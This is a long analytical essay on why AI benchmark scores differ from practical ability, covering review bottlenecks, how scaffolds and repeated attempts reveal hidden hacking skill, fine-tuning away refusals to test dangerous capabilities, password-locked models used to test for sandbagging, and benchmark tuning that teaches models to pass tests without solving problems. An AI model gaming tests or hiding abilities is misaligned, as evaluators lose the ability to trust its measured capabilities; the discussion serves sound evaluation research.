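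Later tools have had much larger effects, at least on the early stages of software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because developers in a present-day comparison group might be using AI without leaving a public trace. They estimate that three generations of tools together (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone) raised the number of commits, or saved changes to a program, by 180%. The number of projects rose by 50%, and the number of releases, the packaged versions meant for users, rose by 30%.

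Demirer and colleagues put the decline down to human bottlenecks. In their model each stage of production combines what arrives from the stage before with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes. With the values they fitted to autocomplete, the standard formula for such a process is

> output = (0.75 × U⁻³ + 0.25 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where U is the output of the previous stage and H is human effort, both equal to 1 before AI. If people do no more than before, H stays at 1, and however large U becomes, output cannot rise above 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. An unlimited supply of code would therefore raise the output of the next stage by at most 59%.

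| Stage | Autocomplete, measured increase | Autocomplete, increase by the formula | Agents working alongside, measured increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | starting value | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% |

The formula's estimate is within eight points of the measured effect of autocomplete at every stage. Agents exceed the formula's upper limit because they also do some of the work at later stages, such as opening pull requests, but their effect on releases is still small.

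A bottleneck in human review looks like slow adoption, since the company has yet to rearrange its work. But it may also hide poor code. If reviewers are slow because the code needs a lot of correction, the output data will look the same as if there were too few reviewers. Demirer and colleagues could not measure quality directly, and app store data don't show it clearly either. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, yet the apps launched each month attracted no more ratings in total than before. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have the attention for more apps.

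*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests of a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025. The paper estimates that AI multiplied output by 1.46, after comparing developers with their own earlier output and removing changes that affected the whole firm in a given month. It treats the firm as a near-best case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects.

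Pull requests were the firm's declared target, so Goodhart's law applies to them too. The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Review came under strain, as each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not undo merged changes more often than before, which is some evidence against a collapse in quality, though He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects.

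In projects the firm had started since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older projects, output rose by 12%, which could be due to chance. The slowdown that Becker and colleagues found fits this pattern, because they studied old, large projects with strict standards. Old code has many unwritten requirements, and the difference suggests that how much performance is lost in practice depends heavily on the project.

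The two studies of output differ on why the gains grew over time. He and colleagues found that a developer's gain was about 12% on first using AI and roughly double that after nine months, rising with accumulated use. That would mean much of the early shortfall came from slow adoption. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among developers who took up Anthropic's agent Claude Code in its first three weeks levelled off, then jumped when Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. On that account, the early shortfall was partly loss in practice, which a better model reduced. He and colleagues also tested for an effect of model releases, but the test was inconclusive because an invented release date gave as large an effect as the real ones.

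### An app from start to finish

The App Store experiment by Kapoor and colleagues is the main contrary case. Publishing an app involves much that coding benchmarks leave out, such as signing the software, writing a privacy policy and waiting for a reviewer. The only shortfall in practice was that the agent needed one avoidable intervention, over lost login details. The whole experiment cost about $1,000, of which writing the app took $25. The slow step was Apple's review, and almost all the rest of the money was spent on repeatedly checking whether it had finished.

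The app was simple and written from scratch, with no old code to fit and no maintainer to satisfy, so it resembles the firm's new projects much more than those in METR's trial. Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed similar experiments by others. Agents with a good scaffold could sustain long programming tasks, but they were brittle when they had to operate a computer through its screen, and the tasks they could manage there were 10 to 100 times shorter.

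### How much of the gap comes from tuning

None of these studies measured all three parts on the same models and tasks, so they can't be used to divide the gap into percentages. The best single figure is for loss in practice on small fixes, where expert review removed about 24 of 56 points. That figure covers models up to September 2025, several generations behind the current ones, and feedback would recover an unknown part of the loss. Some of the benchmark's problems had leaked, but there is no matching figure for inflation because METR did not run the models on fresh problems. Adoption effects are measured as percentage changes in output, which can't be added to points on a test. Still, inflation cannot be the whole explanation, because the maintainers rejected much of the work that had earned full marks.

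Tuning inflates scores, and it may add to the loss in practice where it teaches models to pass tests without solving the problem. It doesn't cause vague requests, unwritten rules in old projects or delays in reviewing pull requests. Scores for an ability that nobody has tuned for should therefore not be inflated, except by accidental leaks and loopholes in the tests, but the other two parts of the gap can remain. Anyone who uses the software gap to judge such an ability should subtract less than the whole gap, though based on METR's figures the amount to subtract could still be large.

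## How abilities that nobody elicits are measured too low

The elicitation shortfall is the only term in the accounting identity that raises the estimate of what a model can do. Researchers measure it by taking a test on which a model did badly, improving the conditions and running the same model again. In 2024 two teams did this with hacking tests, and both found that the original conditions had caused most of the failures.

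### Two hacking tests run again

CyberSecEval 2, a 2024 benchmark from Meta, includes tasks in which a model must write an input that exploits a memory flaw in a small program. The models did badly, and Meta concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence in their present state. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought Meta had made the tasks unrealistically difficult. The prompt contained a whole source file and allowed only the bare answer, so the model could not reason first or test its answer. They built a scaffold called Naptime, which lets a model browse the code, run Python scripts, watch the program in a debugger and submit an input for automatic checking. The table gives average scores on the "buffer overflow" tasks, where 1 is a full pass.

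| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Meta had reported 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo. Repetition alone raised the score to 0.20, and all of that came from partial credit for inputs of roughly the right length. The tools helped more, but only for the stronger models, because chaining several tools together takes some skill. Neither Meta's prompt nor Naptime's mentioned that the program had a flaw to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence that did, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

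On a second group of tasks, which tested more advanced memory errors, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper and 0.76 in Naptime. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some of the programs had an unintended easy solution. With that removed, the model scored 0.55 in Naptime and 0.32 with Meta's prompt, given 20 attempts each. The easy solution had inflated the 0.76, so Meta's score had understated the model's ability by less than it first seemed.

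The other re-run used InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The benchmark's creators reported that GPT-4 solved 40% of them. Google DeepMind reported 29% for its Gemini 1.0 model, and a later team reached 72% with an elaborate scaffold. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reached 95% with simple methods in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024).

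These four figures come from different models, and the Palisade team left out 15 challenges that it judged unsolvable, most of them because they needed web pages that were no longer available. A fairer comparison keeps the model and the 85 remaining challenges fixed. With the benchmark's basic agent, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 in one attempt and 43 when it had ten attempts at each. The basic agent showed the model only its last five steps, cut the output of each command to 500 characters and stopped after ten actions, sometimes when the model had found the flag but not yet submitted it. The team gave GPT-4o its full history, more turns, standard hacking tools and a prompt that made it reason before each action. It then solved 79 within five attempts. (The 95% comes from a version that used a stronger model, o1-preview, for planning.)

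GPT-4o may have seen some of the challenges in training. When the team told the agent to submit flags without doing the work, it got nine right, though seven of those challenges may simply have been easy. Subtracting all nine from the final total and none from the first still leaves an increase from 26 to 70 solved challenges.

These shortfalls are probably larger than usual, since both teams re-examined results they had reason to doubt. The skills involved are also elementary. Glazunov and Brand thought that models still had to improve substantially before they could have much effect on security researchers' daily work.

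### One attempt or fifty

Of all the ways to elicit more from a model, repetition is the easiest to calculate. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is

> 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 5% of independent attempts (p = 5%), it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts (k = 50). A tester who tries the task once will most likely record a failure, and ten attempts will all fail 60% of the time. It takes 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

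The 92% is useful only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded. Hacking attempts are often easy to check, because the program either crashes or it doesn't, so an attacker can run the model 50 times and discard the failures. Someone who has 50 different suggestions for rescuing a failed laboratory experiment but can't test them still has only a 5% chance of picking a good one. Picking the most common answer helps only if that answer is right. The OpenAI study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tried this on two biology tests and found no improvement.

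The formula applies to a single task, and using a benchmark average for p gives too high a figure. GPT-4o solved 30% of the InterCode challenges in one attempt, so the formula predicts 97% after ten attempts, but the model solved only 50%. Current models show the same gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its newest flagship model, reports results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four, where the formula would predict 96%. Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

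The predictions are too high because tasks differ in difficulty. A model that scores 5% may have a 5% chance on every task, or it may always solve one task in twenty and never the rest. With fifty attempts at each task, its score rises to 92% in the first case and stays at 5% in the second. An evaluator has to repeat the test to find out which case applies.

Longer attempts can help more than extra ones. In the Naptime tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 0.6 on the advanced tasks with 20 attempts of up to 16 steps each. Doubling the attempts raised the score to 0.68, while doubling the step limit raised it to 0.76.

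### What a failed test shows

A model can do something if there is some way of using it that gets the result. One success proves this, provided the model had not seen the answer in training and did not exploit a loophole. A failure proves only that the model did not succeed under the conditions the testers chose, and no one can try all the others.

A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the test is better at eliciting that ability. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have an ability or lack it. If a model with the ability would pass only 30% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the tested model has it from 50% to 41%. If elicitation is good enough for a model with the ability to pass 95% of the time, a failure lowers the probability to about 5%. Wallace and colleagues call poor results on their hacking tests a strong indicator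 that a model lacks skills it would need for attacks. They had first trained the model specifically for hacking, which makes the claim much more reasonable than it would be after one attempt with a plain prompt.

METR advises evaluators to find out why each run failed before they count it as evidence of inability. It calls a bottleneck spurious if it has little to do with the underlying ability and a small fix that works on nearly any task can remove it. For example, a bug in the scaffold may cut off the instructions, or the model may submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. An attentive person without subject expertise can usually spot such failures, and the same one tends to recur. A real bottleneck has no obvious fix. For example, the model may misunderstand a technical concept or lose track of earlier information in a long task.

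METR recommends that evaluators repair spurious bottlenecks wherever they find them and rerun the task or, in clear cases, count the run as a success. Evaluators should also try to fix real bottlenecks, but only on practice tasks, and accept the failures that remain on the test, because fixing those would fit the agent to the test. Some failures fall in between because a fix that helps on one task hurts on another. For example, a model that checks every step may make fewer mistakes but run out of budget. METR offered this scheme as informed guesswork and had not tested whether failures actually fall into these categories.

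Refusals are the clearest spurious reason for low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and scoring programs usually mark a refusal as a wrong answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify, scored zero on one test of written answers about biological threats. Wallace and colleagues attribute the zero purely to refusals. A version that OpenAI had trained to comply, and had also trained further in biology, scored above human experts. For the same reason, OpenAI ran some of its hacking tests of Astra without the safeguards it puts on the public version, which refuses to write working exploits.

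### From prompts to scaffolds

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put many kinds of improvement on one scale. They collected techniques that developers and users apply after a model's main training, such as better prompts, tools, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and small amounts of further training on selected data. For each they asked how much more computing power the main training would have needed to give the same gain:

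> compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is what an unimproved model would need to match the improved one. Toolformer, for instance, was a fairly small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain was more than 20-fold. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in computing power. Any extra training they needed typically used less than 1% as much computing power as the main training.

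Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other papers rather than running experiments. The figures came mostly from the papers that introduced each technique, and researchers rarely publish such papers about techniques that failed. Each gain also holds only for the benchmark it was measured on. A calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic but not translation.

Since then developers have built some of these techniques into their models. The 2023 list included asking a model to think step by step, which current reasoning models do without being asked. Prompts now seem to matter much less on simple tests. Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings with gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. The scores ran from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain. Scores on this test also hardly depend on who runs it. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5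 and Epoch AI measured 84.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch found no significant difference for the other leading models it checked either.

Scaffolds still strongly affect how well agents score. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15. The interface through which a tester sends requests to the model can matter too. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference between two interfaces for its own model on a test of customer-service agents. Independent testers often use an interface that works with every company's models, but some companies support only part of their models' features through it.

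Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold for *SWE-bench Verified* in February 2026, according to its page on the benchmark, so even a specialist tester was still finding room for improvement on one of the field's best-known tests. A company whose model scores 15 points too low on a famous coding test will usually find out and publish a better figure. Shortfalls in neglected abilities differ mainly in that people take longer to notice them.

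However, the 15 points may not all be underestimated ability. Epoch warns that adapting the scaffold to each model risks "hill-climbing", or making small changes and keeping those that raise the score. Some of those changes will help only on that test.

### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or create it?

Fine-tuning, or further training, is the strongest form of elicitation and the hardest to interpret. Most of it falls somewhere between removing refusals and teaching a new skill, and there are a few ways to judge where.

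One way to tell whether training brought out an existing ability or taught a new one is to compare the amount of training with how broadly the model improves. If a few hundred examples improve a model's work on many problems that don't resemble them, the examples can hardly have taught the whole skill. A gain that appears only on close copies of the training examples is more likely to be a new, narrow skill or the result of tuning to the benchmark.

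Another check is to give a weaker model the same help. The Naptime results are an example, although the help was a scaffold and not training. With identical tools, GPT-4 Turbo got a perfect score on the buffer overflow tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21. The tools therefore can't have contained the solutions, and most of the difference must come from the models.

Evaluators can also check their method on a model whose abilities they know. They train the model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, then see whether fine-tuning without the password restores its performance. If it does, the method can reveal a hidden ability. But this test provides little evidence about a model that may never have had the ability.

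Tools make it harder to distinguish revealing an ability from creating one. Fine-tuning taught Toolformer when to pass a sum to a calculator, but it neither revealed nor created an ability to do arithmetic in the model itself. For someone assessing risk, it makes little difference whether the skill lies in the model or in the calculator if an attacker can use both.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most serious attempt in these sources to measure how much fine-tuning can add to a dangerous capability. Before releasing the model in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, aiming to match what an expert attacker could do with a seven-figure computing budget. Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute the rise partly to fewer refusals and partly to greater capability, but they do not say how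 much each contributed.

The fine-tuned model still fell short of OpenAI's o3, an older, closed model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both biology and hacking. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On four external tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two were about level on average. The fine-tuned model remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. It also remained behind o3 in hacking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field.

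This is evidence that shortfalls can be modest. A skilled team with OpenAI's best training methods and every reason to try hard did not raise the model's middling hacking and biology skills to an outstanding level. But OpenAI had already given gpt-oss long general training with the same methods, so Wallace and colleagues expected no dramatic change. A less thoroughly trained model might gain more. OpenAI also wanted to release the model and was judging its own work. The study covers one model from 2025, and a stronger one might respond differently to the same training, just as the stronger models gained most from Naptime.

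Together with the 2024 re-runs, the study suggests that the size of the shortfall depends mainly on how hard somebody has already tried to elicit the ability. A plain prompt and a single attempt can miss nearly everything, while a developer's full effort may miss little. The second premise of the four-step argument is therefore sound for tests run with little effort. Whether it applies to a particular test of a dangerous capability depends on how the testers ran it, so an evaluator who wants the score to be treated as an upper limit has to report the attempts, tools, budget and training behind it.

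For a company deciding on safeguards, whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or creates it matters less than how much the fine-tuning costs. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so outsiders can obtain an ability that takes a few thousand dollars of training to produce, whether or not the model already had it. Only the developer, or a thief who has copied the model, can do the same with a closed model. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, in which developers would apply protective measures at a lower level of ability than the one they consider dangerous, to allow for improvements that come after release.

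### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A recent result shows how difficult it can be to tell elicitation from tuning. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs it, keeps most of the games private. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a person. At the launch in March 2026, the score for a level was the person's number of actions divided by the agent's, squared, so an agent that took twice as many actions as a person got 25%. Developers pay attention to the series. Four leading companies published scores on its earlier tests in 2025, according to the organisation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

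ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two scaffolds. The standard scaffold is the same minimal interface for every company's model, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The "provider adapter" uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes the record of the game when it grows too long. ARC Prize ran both scaffolds at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

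| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard scaffold and maximum reasoning. The 99.9% run was also the cheaper of the two best runs, at $18,817 against $26,098. Every run in the table cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's published testing policy, so strictly applying that limit could have hidden the result.

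On the standard scaffold, a little reasoning was worse than none. This may be because when the model reasons privately, it leaves some of its conclusions out of its notes and loses them after the move. With reasoning off, all its working goes into the visible reply, which the scaffold keeps.

OpenAI had found this weakness two months earlier, as described in its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on a set of puzzle games. They found that the scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With the two memory settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The InterCode agent of 2023, with its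 five-step memory, had failed for much the same reason.

This is arguably tuning, since OpenAI looked for better settings because one benchmark score had disappointed it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games. One scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. A gain that depends so much on the game probably comes more from the designers' strategy than from the model.

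The two settings contain no information about the games. OpenAI uses them in its own products, and any developer can switch them on. They also helped an older model, and Astra achieved its 99.9% on games that ARC Prize does not publish. Nearly all of the 37-point gap between Astra's two scores is therefore elicitation shortfall. An easy further check would be to switch the settings off in other long tasks and see whether the model gets worse there too. OpenAI's post reports the comparison only for ARC-AGI-3.

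ARC Prize uses the standard score to compare models under identical conditions, and believes that an AI with human-level general ability should succeed without special memory features. The 62.7% is an underestimate only if a reader takes it as the most Astra can do.

A comparison can mislead when only one model's abilities are well elicited. OpenAI's launch table set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard scaffold. A footnote mentioned the different settings, but much of the press, including TNW, repeated the scores and left this out. On the standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol but 37 points smaller than the reported improvement.

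The scores from the two scaffolds cannot show whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games, because such training would inflate both. ARC Prize checks for this by comparing results on its public and private games, but the comparison works only if a developer has practised on the public ones in particular.

Other models may have shortfalls of the same size. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level with a scaffold that Nvidia built. Companies looked for the missing points on that test because a high score is good publicity. A developer has much less reason to look after a low score on a test of hacking or biological weapons, since a higher score could oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release.

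## Whether training on targeted tasks raises untargeted abilities

While a low score on a hacking test goes unexamined, training the model for other purposes can change how well it hacks. Training it to program may raise its hacking ability through spillover, because hacking and programming both require reading code and carrying out long plans. The opposite effect is diversion, in which a company moves staff, computing power and training time from unmeasured abilities to measured ones.

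The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the standard model of diversion in 1991. In it, a worker divides their effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If effort on one task comes at the expense of another, a bonus for the measured tasks leads the worker to neglect the rest, and the employer may do better to pay a fixed salary. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on whatever the test leaves out. If working on the measured tasks makes the unmeasured ones easier, the bonus helps both.

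An AI company that competes on headline benchmarks is in much the same position as the teacher. But a model keeps most of what it has already learned, so diverting effort to benchmarks will usually just slow the growth of its untargeted abilities. Those abilities decline only if the new training disrupts something the model could already do.

### One general ability and many specific ones

Suppose a model's score on any test depends partly on a general ability that helps on every test, and partly on something that helps on that test alone:

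> score = loading × general ability + specific part

The loading is how many points the score gains when general ability rises by one unit. The specific part covers everything else, such as practice on that kind of problem or familiarity with the test's format.

In a hypothetical example, a coding test has a loading of 0.8 on general ability and a specific part of 10, and a hacking test has a loading of 0.6 and a specific part of zero. A model with a general ability of 50 scores 0.8 × 50 + 10 = 50 on coding and 0.6 × 50 = 30 on hacking. If the developer then trains the model until its coding score reaches 70, the effect on its hacking score depends on how much of the 20-point gain came from general ability and how much from the specific part.

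| Source of the coding gain | General ability | Coding score | Hacking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| All from general ability | 75 | 70 | 45 |
| Half from general ability | 62.5 | 70 | 37.5 |
| All from the specific part | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| All from the specific part, with 5 points of damage to hacking | 50 | 70 | 25 |

A one-point coding gain from general ability also raises hacking by 0.75 points (0.6 divided by 0.8), but a gain from the specific part does not raise hacking.

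A gain specific to the trained task does not necessarily mean the score is inflated, because a model that has learned to fix one kind of bug may do equally well on new bugs of that kind without getting better at hacking.

Outsiders usually see only the scores. If the hacking score rises from 30 to 45 while coding rises from 50 to 70, the whole hacking gain may be spillover. Or the developer may have trained the model on hacking tasks and added 15 points to the part of the score specific to that test. To tell which happened, an outsider needs to know what the training contained or have an experiment that controls it.

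### Seven models tuned for SWE-bench

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) compared seven publicly available models with the open Alibaba Qwen models they were built from. Other teams had trained the seven on records of agents fixing reported software problems, the kind of task in SWE-bench, and reported gains of between 13 and 33 points on SWE-bench Verified.

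The researchers then tested the models on other coding tasks. Three came from Django, a web framework that supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so any general gain in coding had a good chance of showing up. In these tasks, the models wrote a function from its description, completed a half-written function, and found and repaired a function that the researchers had corrupted. Each of these tests had 359 items. The researchers also used LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles, as a more distant comparison. The table gives the median change across the seven models, calculated from the paper's results.

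| Test | Median change, in points | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | +27.4 | 7 of 7 |
| Writing a function | +2.5 | 6 of 7 |
| Completing a function | −5.0 | 1 of 7 |
| Repairing a function | −6.7 | 1 of 7 |
| LiveCodeBench | −0.9 | 2 of 7 |

Of the 28 results on the other tests, 18 were worse than before the training. Even on the test with the largest gain, scores rose less than a tenth as much as on SWE-bench Verified. Small differences may be noise, since the models had one attempt at each item and a score of about 65% on 359 items has a standard error of 2.5 points. But the losses on completion and repair were larger, and they occurred in six of the seven models.

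Some of the losses occur because a model fails to show an ability it still has. One team's smallest model fell from 52.9% to 5.9% at writing functions, partly because it stopped following the instructions. It had probably learned one way of working so thoroughly that it answered in the wrong form, and a little more training might well bring the ability out again. Most of the other models kept to the format and still didn't improve.

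Shibaev and colleagues also trained two Qwen models separately on each of the three Django tasks. All six resulting models improved on the task they were trained on, by 5 to 23 points. In 13 of 18 comparisons, they did worse on tasks they were not trained on.

These experiments are evidence that training on one task does not automatically improve a model's performance on others, even neighbouring tasks in the same project. They are weaker evidence about hacking. The researchers gave the models no scaffold, because they wanted to see how training had changed the models themselves. But SWE-bench also rewards searching through a large project, running tools and recovering from mistakes, skills a hacking agent also needs. Tests with a single written answer could not show whether training had improved those skills.

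The models are also small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters. Their final round of training was narrow, whereas large companies train their models on a much wider mix. Shibaev and colleagues accept that recent leading models have improved at many kinds of coding, and that gains across a broad range of benchmarks are better evidence of general improvement than gains on one.

### How far scores move together

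Across many models, a single number predicts most benchmark results fairly well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a model of this kind to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Each AI model gets one capability number C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, which plays the part of the loading:

> score = σ(α(C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The formula has no term for abilities particular to one benchmark, so any difference between the predicted and actual scores comes from either noise or such an ability.

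The formula accounted for 71% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. These figures probably overstate the fit a little, because the method estimates about 250 numbers from those 1,324 scores. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things.

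The capability number also predicts METR's time horizon, a measure outside the set. A straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon accounted for 85% of the variation. When the researchers fitted a line using only SWE-bench Verified scores to some models and tested it on others, its predictions were worse than guessing the average. There were few models to compare, but this is what one would expect if scores on a heavily targeted benchmark contain a large specific part.

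*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on safety tests with a measure of their general capability. Scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or computer attacks, closely tracked general capability. Such knowledge can grow without being targeted, since a model learns much of it from the same training text that improves its other answers. The result may not carry over to tests of practical help, because guiding someone through laboratory work takes much more than knowing facts about viruses.

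The strong correlations and the results of the Django experiments can both be right. Suppose that general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points across models released over several years, and that the specific parts of their scores have a standard deviation of 10. General ability then explains 20² / (20² + 10²), or 80%, of the variation in scores. Among the leading models of a single season, the standard deviation of general ability might be only 5 points. If it is still 10 for the specific parts, general ability explains only 20% of the variation. Companies tune their models in the final stages, when the differences that matter are small.

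Correlation across models is also poor evidence about what causes the gains. A company with more money trains a larger model and trains it for more tasks. Scores on all the headline benchmarks would then rise together even if training on one never helped with another. Researchers and companies already use most of the 38 benchmarks to show progress, so a strong correlation among them is weak evidence about abilities that nobody has targeted.

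### Where Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from

The best test of spillover would be a dangerous capability that improved sharply although its developer had not trained for it. Anthropic says this happened with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. Mainly because of this ability, the company gave access only to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software.

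*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's own tests of the model. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6, its previous leading model, turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into exploits (working attacks). Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. In another test, each model ran once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, and Anthropic graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 got past the second level once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, full control over what the program does next, on ten targets. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also found Mythos Preview a step up from its predecessors in tests that included attacks on simulated networks.

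Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model for these abilities. According to Carlini and colleagues, they "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The improvements that help a model fix security flaws, they add, also help it exploit them.

An outside commentator who claims no inside information offers a rival explanation. He thinks Anthropic trained Mythos Preview directly on hacking tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Hacking suits this method well because open-source software offers many targets and a program can check automatically whether an attack worked. Anthropic already had test environments for safety evaluations and could easily have turned them into training material. The commentator also points to the pattern of gains, which were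 very large in hacking, substantial in coding and smaller in most other fields. He argues that a sudden rise in one ability usually means that somebody has worked on it.

The two explanations partly overlap. General coding ability still matters in the rival account, because reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen if the model never succeeds. Anthropic's wording would be accurate if the company had trained the model to find and fix security flaws but not to exploit them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't list the training tasks. It describes training on public web text, other datasets and text written by AI models, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning".

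A sharp rise in a model's success rate on exploits is weaker evidence of direct training than it looks, because an exploit succeeds only if every step does. In the Firefox test, Anthropic reported success rates of about 0.8% for Opus 4.6 and 72% for Mythos Preview. If an exploit takes ten independent steps, those rates correspond to 62% and 97% success on each step. With thirty steps, they correspond to 85% and 99%. A general gain in reliability can therefore turn a model that almost never finishes into one that usually does. Such a gain would also sharply raise success on other long tasks, so if Mythos Preview improved far more on exploits than on ordinary programming jobs of similar length and difficulty, direct training would become the likelier explanation.

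The general scores partly support Anthropic's account. Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index includes benchmarks that are not public. *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi's newsletter review of the system card, reports that this index also rose above its earlier trend with Mythos Preview. The review attributes the rise to the model's greater size, and a larger model would be expected to improve at many things at once.

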